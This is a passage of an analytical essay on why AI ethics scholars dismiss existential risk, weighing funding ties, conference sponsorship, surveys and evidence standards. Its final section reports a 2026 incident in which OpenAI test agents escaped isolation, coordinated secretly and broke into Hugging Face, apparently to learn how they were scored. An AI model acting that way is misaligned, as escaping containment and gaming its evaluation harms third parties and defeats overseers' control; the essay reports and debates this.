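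The same scholar would also lose some authority as an expert. If loss of control is a leading danger, the people who test and control models know most about it, and knowledge of welfare offices counts for less. The critics also believe they warned about AI first. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* complains that the pause letter of 2023 presented its signatories as the first to foresee the threat and ignored a long tradition of critique, much of it by feminist scholars. To join in, a scholar who had warned about AI companies for ten years would have to agree with people who seemed never to have read those warnings.

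Accepting existential risk can also conflict with scholars' politics. Many critics believe that talk of superintelligence serves the technology companies, so accepting the risk can feel like endorsing their marketing. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some people rejected the idea of building bridges or finding value on both sides. Others in AI ethics wanted safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Scholars with this second view could accept the risk without giving up their politics.

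The evidence for all these disadvantages is thin. Burrell and Metcalf explain why they refuse the debate, but they don't describe a colleague who joined it and suffered for it. Bo and colleagues asked researchers how much twelve obstacles had kept them from doing studies with human participants. Damage to their careers came last, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 4. The question was about methods, and people who had already left the field couldn't answer it. Still, the low score suggests most researchers don't feel that colleagues police their choices, although a few interviewees did.

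### What a critic would gain by joining in

The most obvious gain from joining in is a larger audience. Roytburg and Miller's data for 2020 to 2025 include 15,407 papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, even without its 2025 edition, and 1,473 from the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES combined. A scholar who presents an audit as a test of a model's reliability can submit it to either kind of conference.

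Technical work also brings prestige. One researcher in a theoretical group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with people because her colleagues would assume she was doing "woman" research. A doctoral student whose adviser cared about benchmarks and artificial general intelligence was slipping social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Neither was talking about existential risk, but if junior researchers disguise their methods to please a technical adviser, some probably adopt the vocabulary of safety for the same reason.

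Safety nonprofits and companies also run fellowships that train junior researchers, and government safety institutes need people who can test models. These jobs and fellowships mostly suit people with technical skills. Bo and colleagues note that earlier grant programmes, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, focused mainly on technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, had seen signs that funders were beginning to include social research.

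Scholars without technical skills may become junior partners if they join in. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference for both fields, but one participant said that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another said that this year's attempts to bring people together hadn't quite worked. An ethnographer respected at FAccT may do better professionally by staying away, whatever they think about extinction risk.

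### Different standards of evidence

The disciplines may disagree because their standards of evidence differ, for good reasons, and status may have little to do with it. People who study technology in use have seen many confident predictions about it fail and have met people who were harmed while experts were looking elsewhere, so it is reasonable for them to require an observed harm before asking a government to act. They may also doubt that a model's danger can be judged in isolation. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) contrasts tests that treat a model as an isolated predictor with approaches that study how models, people and institutions shape each other. A researcher who takes the second view will find most forecasts of a rogue machine badly posed, even if their career doesn't depend on it.

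The critics also describe the evidence fairly accurately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, finds robust evidence for harms such as AI-generated media, but relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities. People outside the critics' disciplines make the same objection. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk and finds that its central claim is that untestable predictions are not science. Andreessen has investments to protect but no standing in critical technology studies, so scholars don't need a stake in that discipline to find the argument convincing.

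A standard of evidence that works well for publishing findings can be too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. A journal loses little by rejecting a weak paper on extinction, but a government that waits for proof of extinction will get it too late to act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks.

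*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a standard that both fields could use. It grades evidence by its quality and by whether it supports the risk or counts against it, and rates loss of control as "weakly plausible". It treats weak evidence as a reason to look for more. It labels very low-quality evidence "speculative" in either direction, so anyone who claims the risk is negligible needs good evidence too. A strict standard alone therefore can't explain why a scholar denies the risk outright. The scholar may have an argument about mechanisms or a stake in denying it.

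An experiment could test whether AI ethics scholars dismiss existential risk because of their standards of evidence or to protect their territory. Researchers would send reviewers in the field short papers that forecast harm from a system nobody has built, with equally strong evidence in each. Half the reviewers would get a paper about mass surveillance, and half would get one about humans losing control of the system. Reviewers should be equally hard on both papers if standards explain the dismissal, and easier on the surveillance paper if they are protecting their territory.

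Sociologists who study pandemics or nuclear accidents would also be a useful comparison, because they have much the same training as many critics but nothing to gain or lose in the quarrel over AI. If they too find forecasts of extinction worthless, the critics' training probably explains their dismissal. If they are more open to such forecasts, status within AI ethics becomes a better explanation.

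The survey by Bo and colleagues is the closest thing so far to a test of whether disciplinary training leads people to dismiss extinction risk from AI. If it did, the 26 sociotechnical researchers should have rated extinction a smaller risk than the 32 technical ones did, but there was no significant difference. Respondents overall rated extinction among the higher risks, alongside biased decisions. However, most of them came from a conference for both fields, and groups this small could hide a moderate difference. Asking everyone who has published at FAccT the same question would give much stronger evidence.

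## What ties to technology companies do

One of the more visible ties is in peer review, where some of the people who judge a scholar's papers work for the companies the papers are about. The FAccT conference lists about 120 area chairs for 2026, who each oversee the reviews of a batch of submissions. Roughly a fifth of them list a technology company as their employer, including eight at Google and four at Microsoft.

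### Kinds of tie and where to find them

| Tie | Where to look | What the record tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Affiliations on papers and conference pages | Part-time and second posts |
| Past jobs and internships | The scholar's CV or website | Whatever the scholar didn't list |
| Research grants and awards | Acknowledgements, CVs, the company's own announcements | The sums |
| Fellowships for doctoral students | CVs | Awards from early in a career |
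| Computing credits and access to data | Acknowledgements | Their cash value and any conditions |
| Conference sponsorship | The conference's sponsor page | How much each sponsor paid |
| Company-backed institutes | Annual reports and tax returns | Donors who give through an intermediary |

FAccT reports its final budget on its Slack channel, which outsiders may not see, but a reader can estimate what each sponsor paid from the size of its logo on the conference website. According to FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support*, sponsors get a large logo for $50,000 or more, a medium one for $20,000 or $30,000, and a small one for $10,000.

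Some authors also fail to disclose their ties. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article that called for science- and evidence-based AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors hadn't listed their company affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

### The 58% figure

The best-known statistic on company money in AI ethics comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla read the websites and CVs of 267 research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI.

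Forty-nine professors counted as working on AI ethics, meaning they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. Sixteen of them gave too little information to determine how they were funded. Of the other 33, 19 (58%) had taken company money. The share of all 49 would be 39% if none of the 16 had taken any, and 71% if all of them had.

The same count gives 52% for all computer scientists with known funding and 58% for those working on any kind of AI. Professors who published on ethics were therefore about as likely to have taken company money as their colleagues in AI. When the Abdallas added doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the figure for ethics rose to 32 out of 33. (Mohamed Abdalla disclosed an internship at Google of his own.)

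The sample leaves out law schools and departments of sociology and philosophy, where many of the critics work, but includes computer scientists who published as few as one fairness paper in five years. It counts a professor who won a single small award early in their career the same as one whose laboratory depends on company money. The Abdallas didn't ask anyone for their views on extinction. They stress that they can't prove the companies meant to influence anybody. They suggest that scholars absorb a company's view of ethics through repeated friendly contact, which is plausible, but counting grants can't show whether it happens.

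Later accounts have overstated the Abdallas' figures. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reported that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from major technology companies. It did not mention that the figure covered only researchers working on ethics, or that some professors' funding was unknown. The Abdallas also found that ten of seventeen commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had an author with company ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) cites this as 59% of such papers in "top AI journals".

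Gnewuch and colleagues did a newer and much larger study, though it covers AI research in general. They traced funding through the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, which don't include FAccT or AIES. Companies helped fund 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The 10% figure is far below the Abdallas' 58% mainly because it counts single papers, while the Abdallas counted whole careers. It is also a minimum, since authors don't acknowledge all their funding.

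### Who sponsors FAccT

Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) reported the conference's 2022 accounts in their *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which FAccT had commissioned. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's income, and companies supplied 71% of the sponsorship. Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate each gave $75,000, and Microsoft gave $5,000. FAccT spent $190,000 that year on travel support and accessibility grants. If it had refused company money, students and scholars from poorer countries would probably have been affected first.

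Sponsors have no say over papers or speakers, and they can't choose what their money pays for. They get free registrations, and those giving $30,000 or more also get access to a database of attendees who have agreed to be listed. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that this gives rich sponsors an advantage in recruiting. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Amazon may hesitate to write a paper attacking the company, even if nobody there has discouraged it.

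Members of the steering committee, which approves sponsors, also have ties to technology companies. Of its 72 members, 18 had links to companies that often sponsor the conference, and seven of those links were to Microsoft. Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review states that he has a conflict of interest. The committee still rejected Google and Meta as sponsors for 2022. But Meta was a sponsor in 2025, along with Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025).

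The field disagrees about corporate sponsorship. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports a poll from the summer of 2025 in which 34% agreed that big companies shouldn't sponsor the conference and 43% disagreed. When asked about ending financial support for attendees to reduce reliance on sponsors, 72% opposed it. The 128 participants chose to take part, and their number equals only about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main Slack channel.

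### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 Amazon and the NSF also committed up to $10 million each over three years to university research on fairness in AI, as reported in ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The NSF told applicants that Amazon would not help select proposals. According to AIwire (2019), this did little to reassure sceptics, who thought Amazon, Facebook and Google were gaining too much influence over guidelines on fairness and accountability.

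Amazon had helped choose the programme's subject, so it could benefit without choosing the winners. The NSF justified the programme by arguing that society will accept AI on a large scale only if it is trustworthy, which requires ways to assess its fairness. By 2021 the NSF was offering between $600,000 and $1 million per project. A professor who could make an algorithm fairer therefore had good reason to apply, and probably more reason than one who thought companies shouldn't deploy the algorithm at all. A later round funded thirteen projects, including some on reducing bias and on making speech recognition more accessible, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*.

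Amazon's part in this funding is easy to miss because the budgets listed for the funded projects include only the government's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

### Institutes that began close to the companies

Employees of technology companies founded two of the institutes that now campaign against such companies. danah boyd founded Data & Society with a gift from Microsoft while she worked at Microsoft Research. Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, when Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. Whittaker left Google in 2019 after helping to organise staff protests.

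Since then both institutes have moved away from company money and criticized the companies more sharply. The money may have restrained them, or their staff may have stopped wanting it as they grew more critical. Either way, Microsoft's gifts to Data & Society had ended more than five years before the open letters of 2023, so the gifts are a poor explanation for anything its staff said about extinction.

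### Which way company money pushes

Company money can soften criticism of the company's products. The best evidence comes from other industries. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note that drug companies' studies routinely report better results for their drugs, and that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a company's money can help researchers who already suit it to publish and win promotion, an effect Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection".

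AI ethics has its own disputed case, a 2021 FAccT paper auditing hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) object that Pymetrics funded the university team, that the team agreed to test only criteria the company had given it, and that four of the eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including its chief executive. In return, the auditors saw source code that companies normally keep secret. Their findings may well be sound, but they don't cover problems the agreement left out.

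Employees have less freedom than grant holders. The Abdallas cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and the scientists had to consult Google's policy and public relations teams on some topics.

Technology companies differ in what they want scholars to say about extinction, so the direction of the pressure depends on who is paying. A firm that sells hiring software may not care. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed OpenAI's public documents and found that the language of safety and risk dominates them, while the vocabulary of academic ethics is missing. A scholar who wants to work with OpenAI therefore has a reason to use the language of safety and risk. At Meta in 2023, Nick Clegg was much less receptive to speculative predictions.

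| Company | Position on extinction risk | Expected pressure on scholars it pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its head signed the extinction statement in 2023; in 2026 Wilfley and colleagues found that safety and risk dominate its public documents | Accommodation |
| Anthropic | Its head signed the statement in 2023; in September 2026 its head of alignment science put the chance above 10% within a decade | Accommodation |
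| Google | DeepMind's head signed the statement in 2023; a Google vice president co-wrote an article that year calling extinction "extremely unlikely" | Accommodation at DeepMind, unclear elsewhere |
| Meta | Clegg warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems | Dismissal |

These pressures are predictions based on what executives and senior staff have said, and nobody has measured them. A company's position can also change when its executives do, and Clegg has since left Meta. So the relevant position for a particular scholar is the one the company held while it was paying them.

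A company's stated position may also differ from what it hopes to get from research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise, which draw attention away from sugar even when they are good science. An AI company could fund work on extinction to draw attention away from biased products, as many critics suspect. It could equally fund work on fairness to draw attention away from whether anyone can control the next model. Readers would need internal documents to tell such a plan from ordinary philanthropy, and the tobacco industry's documents came out only through litigation.

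If company money strongly influenced these views, scholars funded by Meta should dismiss existential risk more often than scholars funded by OpenAI or Anthropic. At FAccT, the pressures may partly cancel out, since Meta and OpenAI both sponsored it in 2025. Company ties might help explain why a fairness researcher at Meta dismisses extinction risk, but they can't explain the views of the best-known critics. Gebru founded an institute to get away from these companies, and AI Now won't take their money.

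### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper whose main authors were Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, warned that the large language models Google was building into its search engine absorb social biases and take a lot of energy to train. The paper also questioned whether a system that does well on language tests has understood anything. According to Schwab (2021), in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or remove its employees' names, and Gebru refused.

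Gebru left in December. She says that Google fired her, and has always denied resigning. Thousands of employees took her side in a protest against what they called "unprecedented research censorship". Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said that reviewers had one day with the paper instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, and Google declined them and accepted her departure.

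Mitchell defended Gebru in public and lost her own job in February 2021. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*. About a week later FAccT, the conference that Gebru had helped to found and that accepted the paper, suspended Google's sponsorship.

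In both accounts, Gebru refused Google's terms and Google chose to lose her rather than meet hers. Her supporters take this as proof of her independence. It is good evidence that she was independent in judging Google's products, because she gave up a well-paid job rather than take her name off a criticism she believed in. But the dispute wasn't about extinction, and her courage in it doesn't show that she has considered that question carefully.

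The less flattering reading is that losing her job gave Gebru a grievance, and later a public role that depends on opposing the companies. DAIR appeals to donors because of its distance from Big Tech. If Gebru announced that OpenAI and Anthropic were right about existential risk, some of her allies would feel betrayed.

This reading explains why Gebru opposes the companies better than it explains why she dismisses the risk. Someone with a grudge against an AI company could hardly make a worse accusation than that its product might kill everyone, which is roughly what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Gebru's opposition would lead her to dismiss the risk only if she also believed that extinction warnings help the companies, and she could believe that without ever having worked for one. Her doubts about the technology also predate the grievance. In the paper that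 started the quarrel, she and her co-authors had already argued that the models were less capable than they looked, and by her own recollection she was playing down Musk's fears in 2015.

Losing her job at Google may still have hardened Gebru's position, and her former colleagues offer a rough comparison. An earlier version of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that VentureBeat obtained listed four other Google researchers as co-authors, including Mitchell. Mitchell now works at the AI company Hugging Face, and FAccT's 2026 list still shows two of the others at Google. They all put their names to much the same criticism of language models. If losing the job made the difference, Gebru and Mitchell should now be more dismissive of extinction risk than the two who stayed. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and the two at Google may not feel free to say what they think.

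### Independence and where foundation money comes from

Critics can reply that they have spent years fighting for independence from company money. In 2018 researchers withdrew from the Amsterdam Privacy Conference because one of its sponsors was Palantir, which ran a database for the American immigration authorities. Others then campaigned for rules on sponsorship across computing conferences. At FAccT, Young and two colleagues, including Krafft, called for stronger safeguards than disclosure and for more room for activists. Krafft is now an area chair there. FAccT has also accepted criticism of companies despite its ties to them. The organisers of its 2026 conference include staff of Google, Meta and Microsoft, and members of AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, were due to present a paper there on "Big AI's regulatory capture".

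The reply is a strong answer to the claim that the critics secretly work for the industry. But it doesn't show that they have nothing at stake, because an institute that turns down Google's money has to find funding elsewhere.

Most non-corporate money comes from foundations, and Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many of these are funded by fortunes made in the technology industry. The people who made the fortunes often sit on the boards, and the endowments may hold shares in the companies that critics want to avoid. Luminate, the foundation that matched Amazon's $75,000 in 2022, is part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that an academic conference perhaps shouldn't compete for foundation grants with campaigners who have no other source of funding. They see company sponsorship as a kind of tax on the firms that cause the problems.

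Funding from a technology company differs from funding by someone who made a fortune there long ago. Amazon can lose sales because of a paper about it, while Omidyar's foundations lose little if eBay looks bad. Donors who no longer run a company can also disagree with it, and with each other. Omidyar's eBay money supports much of the work on present harms, while Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook money pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risk, regardless of what Meta's executives think of the subject. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric Schmidt's Google fortune, sponsored FAccT in 2025 while also paying for AI safety research.

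## Whether critics' positions follow their stakes

If critics' positions follow their stakes, a critic whose funding or employer changes should soon take a different position. People with nothing to gain from dismissing existential risk should hold other views, and strong new evidence should change critics' minds less than other people's. The public record allows a rough test of each prediction.

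### What changed first, the money or the view

The table lists dated changes in money or employment alongside what some well-known scholars and one institute said. These cases are not a representative sample, because a scholar who quietly rewords a grant application leaves no public record.

| Who | Money or job | Position on existential risk | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Joined Google in 2018, left in December 2020, founded DAIR in 2021 | Recalls disputing it with Musk in 2015; still rejected it in 2026 | The position, by her own account |
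| AI Now Institute | MacArthur grant for national security work in 2026 | Called the concern "speculative" in 2025 | The position |
| Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson | Britain promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 | Called for a broader kind of AI safety in July 2023 | The money |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Wrote with DeepMind researchers in 2021 | Described a gradual form of existential risk in January 2024 | The tie to DeepMind |
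| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and related work doubled in 2025 | Published common ground with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025 | Both in the same year |

Gebru's record is the longest, but its earliest entry is weak because she told Duran about the conversation with Musk eleven years after it took place. A note or an email from 2015 would be better evidence. Her priorities are easier to date. In *We're in a diversity crisis*, a February 2018 interview in MIT Technology Review, she talked about bias and about how few people in AI looked like her. She was then at Microsoft and hadn't yet worked for Google or taken foundation money. Since then she has worked for two technology companies and an institute that lives on grants, and her priorities have hardly changed. If her employers shaped those priorities, all three must have influenced her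 in the same direction despite having different interests.

Margaret Mitchell went from Google to another company, Hugging Face. When TIME asked what about AI kept her up at night, she said it was "less about the technology itself and more about the culture" that creates it. Her answer ranks extinction below other worries without denying it. A company pays Mitchell and foundations fund Gebru's work, but the two former colleagues have similar priorities. Gebru is much blunter about extinction, which may be because of her employer, her temperament or both.

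AI Now turned to military AI before the MacArthur Foundation funded it to do more. Its paper on the use of large AI models for surveillance and targeting, *Mind the Gap*, appeared in October 2024. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that societies had settled how much risk to accept from nuclear and defence systems, and that AI companies were now weakening those limits. The foundation then gave AI Now a grant to "help scale" the work, so it seems to have chosen a group already working on the subject.

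The AI Now Institute's wording is more revealing than its MacArthur grant. In its summary of the 2025 paper, the institute dismisses concerns about "existential risk" as speculative, then warns that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present". The harms it describes are civilian deaths and weaker national security, which are grave but not extinction or anything as permanent. The institute rejects its opponents' forecast but keeps the word "existential", which helps it appeal to officials who worry about security. It was already writing this way a year before the grant.

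Lazar and Nelson are the clearest case of a position that changed after the funding did. Lazar is a philosopher in Australia, and Nelson is a sociologist who had recently run the White House science office. In May 2023, as the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Narayanan and the computer scientist Jeremy Howard published an essay asking whether avoiding extinction was an urgent priority. Six weeks later, after Britain had promised its £100 million, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *Science* about how to do AI safety properly. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and said that only research on both society and software could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

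Both texts locate the danger in the people and institutions that control AI, so they are closer than their subjects suggest, although the timing fits an explanation based on incentives. Telling a new taskforce that its field has the wrong agenda is also an unlikely way to seek funding from it. Nelson joined a United Nations advisory body on AI that October, but as a former head of the White House science office she was an obvious candidate anyway.

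Kasirzadeh's "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" goes further towards accommodation. It distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from one that accumulates. In the cumulative kind, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. AI ethics scholars already study most of these ingredients, so they can accept this version without changing what they research. Accepting it would disrupt their work less than any other form of accommodation, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

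Kasirzadeh's tie to DeepMind predates the article, but the company's head had signed a statement that most readers took to be about sudden catastrophe, and the article directs attention away from that kind of risk. One would need the date of the Schmidt Sciences grant to know whether the money could have influenced the article.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under control. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. In November the two teams published a list of points they agreed on. Both accepted that nobody should yet put AI in charge of critical systems, and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal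 technology if it arrived in today's world. They still disagreed about how soon such an AI might come.

If funding explained critics' positions, these scholars would be expected to soften theirs, because they test AI agents. They have softened slightly, but their concession is conditional and easy to make for someone who thinks the condition is decades away. Narayanan had also given up the distraction argument more than a year before he said so in public, so his views were changing well before he had gained anything from the change. The grant records for their testing work would be better evidence than another reading of the essays.

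The same exercise can also show that people who worry about existential risk held their views before they had a stake in them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a blog post sympathetic to AI safety, links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in technology at the time, and Anthropic, which he now runs, didn't exist. If Gebru's talk with Musk shows that her view didn't come from foundation funding, this debate shows that Amodei's didn't come from Anthropic's share price. Gebru partly agrees. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, republished by Eastmoney (2026), she said that Musk and Peter Thiel had been talking like this since 2012 and that the belief resembled a secular religion.

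If someone held a view before they had a stake in it, the stake can't have created the view. But the stake may still keep them from abandoning it, because Amodei and Gebru would each now lose a lot by changing their minds.

### Researchers outside the quarrel

A good comparison group would know a lot about AI and have no position in AI ethics to defend. The AI researchers in two large surveys come close to this, but the surveys' headline results seem to contradict each other.

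A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, and 5.1% of answers mentioned hype.

In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Alexander reports that in the 2024 survey, which had 1,580 participants, more than half put the chance at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority.

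The same researcher could easily contribute to both results. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about fraud, because it is happening now. That person would write "misuse" in the UCL survey, along with the 97% who didn't mention extinction, and would be counted among the worried half in the AI Impacts survey for answering 10%.

The open question captures what is most on someone's mind, so it can't distinguish a person who thinks extinction is impossible from one who gives it a one-in-ten chance. Only 4.5% of the answers mentioned bias, but that doesn't mean the other 95% of AI researchers consider algorithms fair. The AI Impacts question has the opposite weakness, because it asks people to put a figure on a scenario they may never have thought about. It also covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and sets no deadline, both of which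 should raise the answers.

The share of answers counted as existential risk also depends on how they were labelled. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, says that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0% of answers. Together, existential risk, "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and "safety" make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less because some answers received more than one label.

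Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. Before the public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The study of the event attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and got 2,778 replies, about 14%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that, for some, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would kill anyone.

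If sceptics like Dietterich were more likely to decline the survey, its average risk estimate is too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that somebody should ask researchers about the risk at least once, and that her team invited a wider group in response to earlier criticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says the results seem less robust than they are because people misunderstand the method.

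Neither survey isolates the effect of researchers' stakes on their views. Mitchell complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts left out the FAccT and AIES conferences, and with them much of AI ethics. Karanam's figures don't separate AI ethics researchers from other respondents. Each team also has its own interests and chose a question whose answer suited them. AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the UCL team belongs to a centre for responsible innovation.

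One UCL survey result compares researchers with different stakes, and about the same share named existential risk in industry as in universities. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, mainly citing examples such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. The UCL breakdown is better evidence for this claim, even though the survey's publishers present it as a corrective to such warnings. But it covers only what worries people most, so the two groups could differ a good deal in how likely they think extinction is.

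Researchers may also dismiss the risk because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. This could explain why a computer-vision specialist dismisses the risk, but it explains Gebru's position less well, since she co-wrote a history of the movement behind the arguments.

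A better test would randomly assign one of the two questions to each of a group of researchers who publish at FAccT or at a general machine-learning conference, and record their funders and employers. If people with similar training gave similar probabilities regardless of who funds or employs them, that would suggest that stakes have little influence on their positions.

### How critics answered the break-in at Hugging Face

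In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

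Reporters called Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, more often than any other critic. She was a safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to AI Now's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. She told PBS that she comes from traditional safety engineering, which covers aeroplanes and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill people. According to AI Now's list of press appearances, on 24 July she doubted how serious the hack was, because neither company had given enough detail, and attributed it to "a task with poor parameters". By 18 September she was saying that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data.

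Between those dates Khlaaf seems to have stopped questioning the event and focused on its cause, which is a reasonable response to more information. Her view of extinction didn't change. In September she called such threats "fear-mongering" and told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they become religious arguments.

No experiment can test whether AI will cause human extinction, but part of the theory behind the fear made a prediction that could have proved wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 about systems that earn their reward in unintended ways, and agents that attacked another company to find out how they were being graded fit that description closely. This supports the theory about how AI goes wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that the result will be extinction, since these agents harmed a company's security and killed nobody.

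AI Now's own list of press appearances also allows a rough check on whether attention hardened its position. It has twelve entries for the second half of September, compared with sixteen for the five months before. In April, Khlaaf was already describing Anthropic's warnings about its model Mythos as a "strategic announcement". "Fear-mongering" is harsher, but by then reporters were asking about the end of humanity rather than one product. Meanwhile Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, told the Guardian that the alarm had opened a "really important policy opportunity", so the institute may benefit from a fear it considers exaggerated.

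In her fullest answer, in the interview that Eastmoney carried, Gebru said that OpenAI had trained models to exploit weaknesses and that they did so when tested. She faulted the testers for not isolating the models properly, and said that talk of a superpowerful AI out of control lets the company escape blame. California sued OpenAI in November, similarly alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The state has no reputation at FAccT to protect, so it is possible to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in without sharing the critics' stake.

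Gebru accepts that the agents attacked a real company and disputes who is to blame, so her account doesn't dismiss the break-in. Safety researchers can agree with nearly all of it, because many of them worry about training that produces behaviour the trainers didn't want. But her account omits that OpenAI, even if it trained its agents to hack, didn't ask them to attack Hugging Face. The agents looked for another way to reach their goal, which engineers don't expect a bridge to do.

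The break-in also weakens Virginia Dignum's argument about constructed tests. It began in a hacking test, but the victim was real and not part of the test's design.

In the same interview, Gebru says existential risk from AI doesn't exist and that the scenarios people describe to her make no sense unless the laws of physics don't apply. She also gives no credence to anything said by people who leave the AI companies, such as Jacob Coxon, and wants them to publish their data and code for other scientists to check. That is a fair demand for a technical claim, but it is too strict as a rule for deciding which witnesses to believe. It would have excluded Gebru herself in December 2020, before her paper on language models came out.

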